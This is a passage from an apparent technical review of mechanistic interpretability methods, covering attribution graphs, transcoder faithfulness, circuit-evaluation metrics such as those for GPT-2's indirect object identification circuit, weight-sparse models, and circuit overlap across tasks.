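*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) later supplied part of the missing explanation. An attention head determines how much to attend to each earlier position by comparing a vector at the current position with a vector at that earlier one. If both vectors are sums of latents, the comparison splits into contributions from pairs of latents. In the first example, the important heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" latents in these heads' input at "Sally", the model stopped copying and gave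 generic aunt names instead. In the second example, the heads attended to positions with latents that mark a correct answer, and moving those latents to another option shifted the model's choice.

It remained unclear how the model worked out that 1945 was correct, because error nodes obscured the inputs from other tokens. Because the method uses SAEs on the residual stream instead of transcoders, steps through the MLP blocks are also no longer simple sums, and an edge may hold only for the prompt being studied.

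The graphs also omit inactive latents. Haiku has latents that promote declining to answer, and familiar names suppress them. This suppression is part of why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, but the graph doesn't show it because the suppressed latents are inactive. The researchers found the suppression only by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

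### Whether the substitute computes in the same way

Even a graph with no errors describes the substitute, which might reach the original model's outputs by different steps. Ameisen and colleagues use the term "mechanistic faithfulness" for the extent to which the substitute's steps match the original model's. To test it on 20 prompts, they ablated each latent in the graph, measured how much downstream latents changed in the original model, and compared those changes with the graph's predicted influences. The rank correlation was 0.72.

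The rank correlation is good evidence that the graph distinguishes strong influences from weak ones, but it ignores the size of the effects. Some of the agreement between predicted and measured effects is also nearly automatic. The intervention inserts a latent's output vectors into the model, and the next latent's input is computed from them with the same weights that define the edge. When attention patterns are held constant, the prediction for a direct edge is therefore almost certain to match the measured effect. The more informative test is whether the predicted indirect effects also occur.

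A broader test applies the same disturbance to the local replacement model and the original and compares the resulting changes. One layer later, the changes pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), with a normalized squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies compounded from layer to layer. The direction of the effects drifted gradually, but their size could become very inaccurate. Larger dictionaries did slightly worse on this test, although they had better reconstructions and graph scores.

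Interventions still give some protection against a misleading substitute. In one experiment, Anthropic's researchers suppressed a latent for Texas and activated one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), which is otherwise critical of such substitutes, points out that this answer came from the original model. A substitute that misrepresented the computation would tend to predict effects that don't appear. But the check is coarse, because researchers usually change a whole group of latents at once, often by more than it takes to switch them off, and pick the layer where the effect is largest.

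### When a shorter path is less accurate

A CLT can lose steps that per-layer transcoders show. For example, the model completes the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" with "Denmark". With per-layer transcoders, the graph contains a seven-step path of Copenhagen latents, each activating the next. The CLT collapses them all into latents in layer 1, which makes the graph easier to read and removes a chain that a single missing latent could break.

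But the per-layer graph also shows Copenhagen latents activating a Denmark latent, after which the Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforce each other from layer to layer. The CLT graph doesn't show these interactions. If they occur in the original model, the CLT graph is wrong about how the model works, but it would still get the higher replacement score because its shorter paths have fewer places for errors to enter.

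*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) shows that even a transcoder for a single layer can go wrong in this way. The layer computes the absolute value of each of its inputs as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and a transcoder trained on random inputs recovers exactly these two parts. Olah then made one input, with ones in the first three places and zeros elsewhere, appear in 5% of the training data. The transcoder memorized this input by developing a latent that responds to it and produces the whole correct output, although the layer itself treats the input like any other. The sparsity penalty favors this shortcut because it uses one active latent instead of three.

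To fix this, Olah proposes training the transcoder to match the layer's Jacobian, the table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. In the toy model, this removed the memorized example. He does not expect a perfect match to be desirable in real models, because superposition should blur the Jacobian.

Lange and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* that CLTs have a systematic bias toward shortcuts. They built a small network with known steps that takes four inputs, a to d, each 1 or −1, and checks whether a differs from b and c differs from d. The first layer compares the two pairs, and the second combines the results. Their CLT reproduced both layers perfectly without using any latents in the second layer. Instead, eight latents in the first layer acted as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly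 into the second layer's output. Per-layer transcoders, which cannot write to later layers' outputs, recovered the second step. A graph drawn from this CLT would misrepresent how the network works, even though it would have no error nodes and would therefore score 1 on both completeness and replacement.

The bias comes from how the penalty is calculated. In Anthropic's version, each latent's penalty depends on its strength multiplied by the length of its output vectors concatenated into one. A latent that writes a vector of length 1 to each of nine layers has a concatenated length of √9 = 3, while nine separate latents that each write one such vector have a total of 9. If training only limits the number of active latents, as TopK does, the extra outputs don't count toward the limit. Both methods therefore favor an early latent that writes directly to later layers over a chain of latents that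 follows the model's own steps.

Lange and colleagues also offer preliminary evidence from real models. In GPT-2 small, their CLT used over three times as many latents in the first layer as in later ones, while matching per-layer transcoders used similar numbers in every layer. They also studied how Gemma 2 2B recites a standard software license. The per-layer graph included general latents for lists of present-tense verbs, which also worked on an invented license. They found no such latents in the CLT's graph, and that graph suggested pure memorization. Without knowing the true mechanism, they cannot be sure which graph is right.

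Other researchers have objected that a single layer could compute the toy function, so it may not matter if the CLT treats it as one step, as long as its predictions hold for new inputs. They also note that a lookup table is much easier to build for 16 possible inputs than for natural text. The first objection is reasonable for someone who only wants predictions, but less so for someone who wants to know whether a model worked out an answer or memorized it. Penalizing the outputs to each layer separately is the obvious fix, but in an informal trial on Qwen3 it barely changed how the active latents were spread over the layers.

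Zhuo and colleagues' results support a weaker version of the argument. When layers competed for latents, most of the middle layers got 12 to 14 each, so the computation was not concentrated in the first few layers. Still, layer 3 got 13.8 even though it is easy to reconstruct, and the last layer got 0.9.

### Comparing transcoders with known circuits and neurons

Goodfire tested a CLT on a behavior of GPT-2 small that researchers had already partly explained. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model predicts a later year, and earlier work had found neurons that promote years after the one in the prompt. The CLT contained relevant latents, but they matched the known mechanism only loosely. The most influential one promoted large numbers almost regardless of the starting year, and another contributed only when the year ended in 11. Goodfire selected the latents from a single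 prompt, which may have favored such special cases.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, compared per-layer transcoders with the model's own neurons. They kept only the most active neurons in each layer and trained a linear map to correct the result. The corrected neurons left far more variance unexplained than transcoders did, but they kept the model's output probabilities closer to the original. Some of what transcoders reconstruct therefore seems to have little effect on behavior.

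Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared Jacobians in Gemma 3 4B. The transcoder's Jacobian had a similarity of only about 0.3 to that of the MLP block it replaced, where 1 means the same direction. Latents that closely match a single neuron accounted for nearly all of this similarity, and the remaining latents reached only about 0.05 on their own. Superposition may explain part of the low figure if Olah is right that it blurs the Jacobian. The test also covers only small changes to the input. In two open CLTs, the latents that wrote most strongly to later layers resembled neurons least. They take this as a preliminary sign that the cross-layer connections do not follow the original computation.

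### Replacing latents with their written descriptions

All these tests use the latents' exact strengths, but people understand a latent through a description such as "names of aunts and uncles". In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested whether such descriptions are good enough to run the model on. They trained a transcoder with 32,768 latents, 32 of them active per token, on one MLP block of Pythia 160M, a small open model. A language model wrote a one-sentence description of each latent. Llama 3 8B then read each description with a piece of text and rated from zero to ten how active the latent should be on the last token. Paulo and Belrose rescaled the ratings to match each latent's usual range of strengths, kept the top 32, and fed the result through the transcoder's decoder into the model.

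They compared the resulting loss with that of earlier checkpoints from the model's training:

| What replaces the MLP block | Share of training at which the model had the same loss |
|---|---|
| Transcoder with its real latent strengths | about 25% |
| Transcoder with strengths predicted from descriptions | 10–15% |
| Zero | about the same as with descriptions |

Almost nothing of the block's contribution survived. Without the rescaling, the model performed as if it had barely been trained.

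The main problem was false positives. If the predictor correctly identifies 99% of inactive latents, it still activates more than 300 latents by mistake on every token, ten times the number that should be active. Reducing this to about 32 mistakes would require 99.9% accuracy on inactive latents, but the measured accuracy was around 80%. Rescaling removed many false positives but also many correct predictions.

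This test used one sentence per latent and a small model from 2024, so a stronger predictor with longer descriptions might do much better. Paulo and Belrose also found that a more accurate rescaling, based on the true distribution of strengths, did beat zero. The result also depends on the quality of the descriptions and the predictor, so a poor result does not show that the latents are meaningless. But readers of an attribution graph rely on short labels of the same kind, and the completeness and replacement scores do not depend on whether those labels are right.

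## Removing everything outside a circuit

SAEs and transcoders put a trained approximation into the model, so their scores partly reflect how good that approximation is. Researchers can avoid this by testing the model's own components on one narrow task. They list the heads or neurons they think carry out the task, ablate everything else, and compare what remains with the full model. This score also depends heavily on what replaces the ablated parts, and a circuit that does the task well may still behave differently from the model.

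### How GPT-2 picks the right name

In the best-known example, *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small continues prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so they called the task indirect object identification (IOI). They made the prompts by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each.

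Their main measure was the logit difference, which is the right name's logit minus the repeated name's. A logit is the score a model gives a token before it converts all the scores into probabilities. The difference averaged 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the repeated one. GPT-2 small gave the right name the higher logit on 99.3% of prompts. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that the model's accuracy is only about 80%, probably because some other word can score higher than both names.

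A simple algorithm solves the task: find the names, drop the one that appears twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues traced the computation backward from the output and found heads for each step:

1. **Detect the repeated name.** At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and record where it is. Induction heads reach the same result by another route.
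2. **Inhibit it.** At the last token, four S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) read this record and steer later heads away from "John".
3. **Copy the other name.** Three name mover heads attend to "Mary" and raise its logit.

The inhibition signal contains both the repeated name and its position, and the position matters more. Two other heads, the negative name movers, lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads help the model avoid high loss from overconfident predictions.

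The full circuit has 26 attention heads, each active at one position in the sentence, which is 1.1% of all combinations of head and position. This figure excludes the MLP blocks, which stayed on in every test of the circuit. The model could not do the task when Wang and colleagues ablated all the MLP blocks after the first layer.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over "ABC prompts", which use the same template but three different names, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Anna gave a drink to". The average preserves what the prompts share, including the grammar and the expectation that a name comes next, but removes the information about which name appears twice.

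Let F be the average logit difference, M the full model and C the circuit. They proposed three criteria:

- **Faithfulness:** F(C) should be close to F(M).
- **Completeness:** the two should stay close when the same heads K are removed from both, so |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every subset K of the circuit.
- **Minimality:** every head v should matter in at least one setting, so |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)| should be large for some K.

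Testing for completeness can show that a circuit leaves out duplicate mechanisms. Suppose a network has two identical pathways, either of which can do the task. A circuit containing only the first pathway is perfectly faithful. But if researchers remove that pathway from both the circuit and the model, the circuit fails, while the model can still do the task using the second pathway.

The IOI circuit's logit difference was 0.46 below the model's 3.56, a faithfulness of 87%. The circuit also passed the minimality test, although some heads contributed as little as 1% of the original logit difference. The completeness results were mixed. The circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to check them all. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small gaps, but a search for subsets with large gaps found gaps of up to 3.09, 87% of the model's logit difference.

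A simpler circuit without the negative name movers and some other heads fell only 0.1 short of the full model. Faithfulness alone would therefore favor it over the 26-head circuit, even though the completeness test revealed its omissions much more easily.

Wang and colleagues also tested the explanation without ablation. If the model relies on repetition, repeating both names should make it choose the wrong one more often. Adding the sentence "Mary had a good day" to the prompts raised the share of wrong names from 0.7% to 23%, while adding a sentence about John lowered it to 0.4%. This supports the first step of the algorithm, though they concede that someone could have found such prompts without knowing the circuit.

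### Backup heads

Ablating all three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%, even though these heads normally copy the answer to the output. Other heads took over the copying, and Wang and colleagues added eight of these backup name movers to the circuit. Only four of the eight closely resembled name movers in the intact model. One possible cause of this redundancy is dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network and so favors spare capacity.

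Backup heads make it hard to measure necessity, which is how much behavior is lost when a circuit is removed. Suppose the name movers supply 3 units of logit difference, and the backups supply 2.8 once the name movers are gone. Removing the name movers then lowers the logit difference by only 0.2, even though they supplied nearly all of it in the intact model. The backups could also look useless if researchers ablated them alone. Ablation can also change what the remaining heads do, so a circuit may work differently in isolation than it does inside the full model.

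### The same circuit, scored in different ways

Many later papers subtract a baseline from the score. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, use

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_empty) / (m_model − m_empty)

where m is the average margin, meaning the right answer's logit minus that of its strongest competitor, and m_empty is the margin with no circuit components left on. A circuit with the model's average margin scores 1, and one that favors the right answer more strongly than the model does scores above 1.

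The 26-head IOI circuit scored 0.956 with mean ablation, which replaces the value of each component outside the circuit with its average over ABC prompts. It scored 0.644 with resample ablation, which uses the component's value on a single ABC prompt instead. Averaging probably blurs the details of individual prompts, while a single prompt introduces its own names, which may affect the heads that are still on. A third method, which learns the replacement values that best preserve the model's output, gave 0.906.

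Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, had already found that the IOI score depends on many such details. The score rose with the number of ABC prompts in the average. The 2022 paper defined its circuit by the connections between heads but ablated whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, the median score was well over 100%. Ignoring the token positions that the circuit specifies lowered the score.

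The order of averaging matters too. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives 138%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, which hides how much prompts differ. Miller and colleagues found that the percentages for the middle half of the prompts could span 50 points, and that a few outliers were in the tens of thousands of percent.

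Some of these choices change what the circuit is supposed to explain. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which reports what share of the characters so far are x's. One of the transformer's connections carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same on every input. Setting that connection to zero erases the positions and breaks the program, so by that test the connection belongs in the circuit. Replacing its value with the value from another input changes nothing, so by this second test it doesn't belong.

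For IOI, zero ablation requires the circuit to include the components that make the model predict that a name comes next, while mean ablation does not. Both methods are valid, but a faithfulness score means little unless the reader knows which ablation method produced it.

### Whether circuits reproduce the model's mistakes

All these scores measure how well a circuit does the task. In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues instead tested whether circuits give the same answers as the model, separating prompts the model gets right from those it gets wrong. On the wrong ones, a circuit agrees with the model only if it gives the same wrong answer.

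GPT-2 small preferred the repeated name on 884 of 100,000 IOI test prompts. They tested the manual circuit and three that automated methods had found. ACDC removes connections one at a time if the output barely changes, EAP-IG estimates each connection's importance from gradients, and Edge Pruning learns which connections to keep. All three tried to match the model's full output probabilities, including on prompts where the model was wrong. With mean ablation, the results were:

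| Circuit | Faithfulness | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual, 26 heads | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC, 402 connections | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 connections | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning, about 260 connections | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

On most prompts where GPT-2 fails, these four circuits give the right answer. The circuit with the highest faithfulness reproduces the fewest of GPT-2's errors, as expected, because a circuit that favors the right name too strongly will correct the model's mistakes. Errors are so rare that failing to reproduce them barely affects overall agreement. A rule that always gives the right name, and contains no information about how GPT-2 works, would agree with GPT-2 on 99.1% of all the prompts, more than any of the four circuits.

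With resample ablation, the manual circuit reproduced 40.6% of the model's errors, even though its faithfulness was much lower. But it agreed with the model on only 91.2% of the prompts the model got right, so part of the improvement may come from the circuit making more mistakes.

The rarity of errors in the data used to find circuits only partly explains why circuits reproduce errors poorly. On a set of hard science questions, Google's Gemma 2 2B was wrong on 38% of the examples used to find the circuit, yet a circuit with 1% of the connections reproduced 80.3% of the model's right answers and only 54.4% of its wrong ones. For IOI, giving errors half the total weight in the ACDC search raised agreement on errors from 9.3% to 37.0% but lowered agreement on correct answers from 98.7% to 91.0%.

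### Exceptions to the pattern

The gap did not appear in every case. In the docstring task, a four-layer model reads a Python function and its partly written documentation, then predicts the next argument name from 14 candidates. With mean ablation, the EAP-IG circuit reproduced 69.4% of the model's errors and 65.6% of its correct answers. With resampling, it reproduced 66.3% of each. Resampling also shrank the manual docstring circuit's gap from 41 to 8 points, but mainly because the circuit's agreement on correct answers fell from 77.1% to 47.2%.

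Circuits may also reproduce fewer errors because models tend to be wrong when two answers are nearly tied, and a small disturbance can then change the outcome. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared errors with correct answers that the model had chosen by a similarly narrow margin. This removed some of the gaps. On the hard science questions, one circuit for Llama 3.1 8B reproduced 80.0% of all correct answers, but only 46.7% of those with narrow margins, compared with 54.9% of errors. Margins explained little of the gap for the manual IOI circuit, which under mean ablation still reproduced 94.9% of correct answers and 14.8% of errors after matching.

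### Restoring the omitted heads

Zhang and colleagues then searched for omitted heads that would reproduce the errors the circuit had missed. They added 63 combinations of head and position to the manual IOI circuit and tested the result on 26,000 new prompts, 225 of which the model got wrong. Agreement on errors rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell from 99.34% to 98.93%.

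Random additions of the same structure reproduced between 17% and 41% of the errors. Shifting the original circuit's output toward the repeated name by a fixed amount, with the same loss of correct answers, reproduced only 20%. The improvement therefore depends on which heads are restored. Restoring these heads also makes the circuit more than three times as large, and on a further 5,200 prompts it reduced correct answers by 0.85 points.

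One cause of the recovered errors was the object in the sentence. For example, GPT-2 might complete a sentence correctly when someone "gave a snack to" another person but wrongly when the object is a bone. The restored heads carry information about the object to the S-inhibition heads, which then fail to steer the name movers away from the repeated name. Zhang and colleagues replaced the object information that the restored heads read with the information for "snack". This corrected 107 of the 137 additional errors that the larger circuit had reproduced. When they held the S-inhibition outputs fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared. They could not tell which property of the object matters.

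A second cause was early processing of the correct name. Five first-layer heads, together with later MLP blocks, changed how the name movers recognized that name. Transferring only this change to the original circuit reproduced 35 of the 137 errors.

Zhang and colleagues treat error reproduction as a necessary but not sufficient test of a circuit's correctness, and they give no general method for repairing circuits. Their detailed case study covers only one circuit, so the causes they found may not apply to others. Someone who only wants to know how GPT-2 usually finds the right name can still rely on the original circuit, but it is a poor guide for diagnosing failures.

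### Circuits made of neurons

Heads are large units, and circuits of heads leave the MLP blocks unexplained. Because single neurons are often polysemantic, researchers have mostly used SAE latents for finer circuits. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons can work as well as latents. The paper tested Llama 3.1 8B on subject-verb agreement, where the model must continue "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" rather than "has". A circuit of about 200 MLP neurons had nearly perfect faithfulness, and ablating those neurons removed nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb. Circuits of SAE latents needed about as many units.

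Earlier comparisons had made neurons look worse for two reasons. First, many treated the coordinates of an MLP block's output as the neurons, although these coordinates have no special status. Using the values inside the block, each of which the nonlinear function transforms separately, gave circuits about 100 times smaller. Second, the earlier comparisons used worse estimates of each neuron's importance. Arora and colleagues estimated it with a version of the model in which linear steps replace the nonlinear ones. They used this version only to choose the neurons and ran the final tests on the original model, so their circuits need no error nodes.

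They also traced how Llama answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For this question, they found 257 important neurons and sorted 23 with especially meaningful descriptions into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing a group's activity altered the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Adjusting one "say a capital" neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state for most of 50 such questions.

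A neuron with a clear role in these sentences can have other roles elsewhere. Arora and colleagues also note that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Models trained to have small circuits

Another approach is to train a model whose circuits are easier to find. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on Python code and forced most of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

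They tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15 (a typical probability of 86% for the right answer) when everything outside the circuit was held at its average value. The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of dense models with similar overall loss. Removing a circuit from the full model severely damaged the model's performance on the task.

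The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections, which is small enough to describe completely. In the first layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines the closing mark.

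Another circuit determines how many brackets should close a list by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text. If this is how the model works, a long list should dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. The full model made this mistake, as did dense models of similar capability. This result is stronger evidence than a faithfulness score because the prediction was about inputs outside the original task.

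### Small circuits the model may not use

In *Weight Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained similar models on simple stories and confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits. But the circuit search also worked on a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. It found a circuit with over 95% accuracy using about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for a sensible version with "he" and "she". There was no reason for the full model to contain a mechanism for the nonsense task, so the search must have assembled one by choosing which parts to switch off.

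A further test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the correct next word is "him", referring to the first person. In the prompts used to find the circuit, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun for the gender opposite to the second person's. On new prompts with two people of the same gender, the full model gave the right pronoun 81% of the time. Drori ran the search 100 times with different random starting points, and many of the resulting circuits were almost always wrong on these prompts. Those circuits relied on the opposite-gender shortcut, which the full model was evidently not using.

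Some nodes also responded to different inputs once the rest of the network was off. One responded to male names in the full model but to female names in the circuit. Normalization can contribute to such problems. The model rescales the residual stream before its final step, so when most components are off, it amplifies the few that remain. Holding the scale at its original value made the circuits much larger but did not consistently make them generalize better.

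Drori set ablated parts to zero, while Gao and colleagues set them to their averages, which may give more faithful circuits. In Drori's models, using averages also gave larger circuits, with about 100 nodes for choosing between "he" and "she". Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their own circuits would not pass a stricter test that replaces each irrelevant node with values from other inputs. A reader pointed out in a comment on Drori's post that a search can ablate important parts whose effects happen to cancel. The reader suspects, but has not checked, that this also affects recent circuits made of neurons, and suggests ablating random or deliberately damaging subsets, as Bushnaq and colleagues did for their weight decomposition.

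### What sparsity costs

Gao and colleagues estimate that their weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute for training and use as dense models of comparable capability, partly because current chips process scattered nonzero weights inefficiently. For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero shrinks the circuits but worsens predictions. Enlarging the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant shrinks the circuits and improves predictions, but Gao and colleagues have had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability. They think such models are unlikely ever to match frontier models in capability.

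They also trained sparse models alongside a dense one, with learned maps between the two. Changing a "quote type" node in the sparse model and mapping the change to the dense model made the dense model much more likely to choose the other quotation mark. This suggests that sparse models could help explain dense ones, but the experiments covered only two tasks on a four-layer model.

Limiting how many neurons are active seems to cost less than limiting the weights. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer model on short children's stories, with 8,192 neurons in each MLP block and only eight active at a time. Its loss matched that of a dense model with one-eighth as many neurons. From 35 models of different widths and sparsities, they fitted

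loss ≈ 1.696 × M^−0.038 × K^−0.015

where M is the width of the MLP block relative to the residual stream and K is the number of active neurons. According to this formula, cutting the active neurons from 64 to 8 requires a block about 2.3 times as wide to keep the loss constant. Nobody has shown that the formula holds for large models.

The sparse model's neurons were much easier to understand than those of the dense model with the same loss. A language model wrote a description of each neuron from examples, then used that description to predict when the neuron would be active. Its predictions were right 87% of the time for the sparse model and 61% for the dense model, compared with 50% for guessing.

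The circuits were also small. For "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons preserved 95% of the probability of "eat", and ablating them cut it to a fifth. Of 15 further prompts, 14 reached a faithfulness of 0.95 within 50 neurons, with a median of 12 neurons. However, attention was left intact, the model was already confident in each answer, and the search selected and scored neurons on the same single prompt. The results therefore show that a few neurons can be enough for one prediction, but not that the same neurons would explain other predictions.

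### From one task to the whole model

Even a perfect score on IOI would cover only sentences from 15 templates. The same heads also process other text, and many of them appear in circuits for other tasks, so knowing what a head does in IOI sentences explains only part of what it does in the model.

Gao and colleagues give a rough idea of how large the remainder can be. The main components of the string-closing circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. The main components of the bracket circuit have 283, and the simplified description uses four. The other connections may do nothing on these tasks but still matter on others. Gao and colleagues think researchers could have found the string-closing circuit without choosing a task first, but they doubt this is true of the bracket circuit.

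One way to avoid choosing tasks is to explain each weight wherever it has an effect. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that this works for a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models, but not in a dense one. Explaining many weights separately would still not explain how they combine.

When Leo Gao announced the sparse models on the AI Alignment Forum (leogao, 2025), Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method could extend to the goals and principles behind a model's important decisions, which presumably involve far more than a few neurons. In the paper, Gao and colleagues say they expect circuits for complex behavior to be extremely large even under optimistic assumptions, and that capable models may perform some tasks in ways that have no simple description.

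## Comparing circuits across inputs and tasks

The more components tasks share, the shorter a full description of their circuits can be. Suppose ten tasks each use 30 attention heads. If no two tasks share a head, a full description has to cover 300 heads, most of the 384 in GPT-2 medium. If all ten tasks use the same 24 heads and each adds six of its own, it has to cover only 84. This reduction requires each shared head to do the same job in every task. A head that copies names in one task and does something unrelated in another needs two descriptions.

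### One circuit for two tasks

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick tested whether the IOI circuit also serves a task that looks quite different, called Colored Objects. Each prompt gives a solved example, then describes three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the color of one of them. They used GPT-2 medium because GPT-2 small did poorly on this task, and they first confirmed that the larger model has much the same IOI circuit. GPT-2 medium always answered with one of the three colors but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time.

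Like the IOI circuit, the Colored Objects circuit starts by detecting a repeated word, here the object, and ends with mover heads that copy the answer. In between, it uses "content gatherer" heads to steer the mover heads toward the color of the requested object, while the IOI circuit uses inhibition heads to steer them away from a wrong answer. Counting only the most important 2% of heads at each step, the two circuits together contain 32 heads, 25 of which (78%) belong to both. The other seven are three inhibition heads and a negative mover head in IOI, and three content gatherers in Colored Objects.

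The inhibition heads were also active on Colored Objects, but they spread their attention over both right and wrong colors. Merullo and colleagues forced these three heads and the negative mover to attend only to the two wrong colors. Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, with no new mistakes. The rise alone is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because the researchers had to know the right answer to pick out the wrong colors, and the negative mover directly lowers the logit of whatever it attends to. The effect on the mover heads is better evidence, because these heads attended less to the wrong colors, as the account of IOI predicts, even though the researchers did not intervene on them. Adjusting the inhibition heads alone raised accuracy to 81.5%.

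Circuits for other tasks overlapped much less. In GPT-2 small, the circuit for the greater-than task, the same kind of date completion that Goodfire used to test its cross-layer transcoder, has essentially no overlap with the IOI circuit. In GPT-2 medium, the greater-than circuit has 18 components, of which three are also in the IOI circuit and four are in the Colored Objects circuit. Half of the 18 are MLP blocks, which the researchers did not consider for the other two circuits, so it is fairer to count the overlap as three and four of its nine attention heads. A circuit for naming capital cities shares four of its 16 components, all mover heads, with both the IOI and Colored Objects circuits.

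Merullo and colleagues chose Colored Objects because its solution seemed similar to that of IOI, so their result shows that tasks can reuse the same mechanisms but not how common this is. The overlap also did not persist in larger models. Of the ten most important heads for each task, five were the same in GPT-2 large and none in GPT-2 XL, although several of the IOI heads in GPT-2 XL played the same role on both tasks. Larger models have more heads that can do a given job, so counting identical heads can miss a shared method.

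Li and Subramani cite similar findings for other groups of related tasks. Lan, Torr and Barez (2024) found that several sequence-continuation tasks rely on a shared subcircuit. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025) found that circuits for similar string edits overlap and can be combined to represent more complex edits.

### How much overlap chance produces

The usual measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of parts that belong to both circuits divided by the number that belong to at least one:

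J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

It is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with nothing in common. For IOI and Colored Objects, it is 25/32, or 0.78.

Two circuits chosen at random would also overlap somewhat. If each contains a fraction p of the network, they share about p² of it and together cover 2p − p², so

chance J ≈ p² / (2p − p²) = p / (2 − p)

| Share of the network in each circuit | Chance overlap |
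|---|---|
| 1% | 0.005 |
| 10% | 0.053 |
| 30% | 0.18 |
| 50% | 0.33 |

An overlap of 0.15 is therefore about 30 times the chance level for circuits that each contain 1% of a network, but below the chance level for circuits that each contain 30%. The 78% overlap between the IOI and Colored Objects circuits is clearly not due to chance, since they share 25 heads and random circuits of the same sizes would share about two.

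This formula assumes that every component is equally likely to be chosen, which is rarely true. Llama 3.2 3B has 672 attention heads and 28 MLP blocks, so a tenth of its components is 70. Suppose two circuits of this size both include every MLP block, because the model can do very little without them, and each adds 42 heads at random. They share the 28 blocks and about three heads, so their Jaccard index is 0.28, five times the chance level in the table, even if the two tasks have nothing in common.

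### Parts that every task needs

Li and Subramani tested whether shared parts reveal anything about particular tasks. They used five models with two to four billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, and ran each on six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colors of objects, and the easy and hard halves of ARC, a science exam benchmark.

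For each of 1,000 examples per task, they scored every component with EAP-IG and kept the top 10% as that example's circuit, Cᵢ. The task's circuit, S_P, consists of the components that appear in at least a share P of these example circuits. They then measured how much of each example's circuit the task circuit contains:

Reuse@P = average of |S_P ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ| over all examples

They mainly used P = 50%. If the example circuits were random, almost no component would appear in half of them, so reuse would be zero.

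The necessity test set the task circuit's activity to zero and compared the resulting loss of accuracy with the loss from ablating a random set of components outside the circuit, with the same size and mix of heads and MLP blocks. On average, ablating the circuit removed 56% more of the model's original accuracy than ablating the random set. The random set cannot always match the circuit exactly, because some circuits leave too few components outside them. The addition circuit in Llama 3.2 3B, for example, contains all 28 MLP blocks, so the control has none.

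A circuit can be necessary for a task simply because it is necessary for everything. The researchers therefore also ablated each of the other tasks' circuits:

specificity gap = accuracy lost by ablating the task's own circuit − average accuracy lost by ablating another task's circuit

For example, if a model loses 60 points on addition without the addition circuit and an average of 58 without another task's circuit, the gap is 2 points. Li and Subramani ran all these tests on circuits made of whole components and on circuits made of individual MLP neurons. They repeated the tests with RelP (relevance patching), which scores importance using modified gradients.

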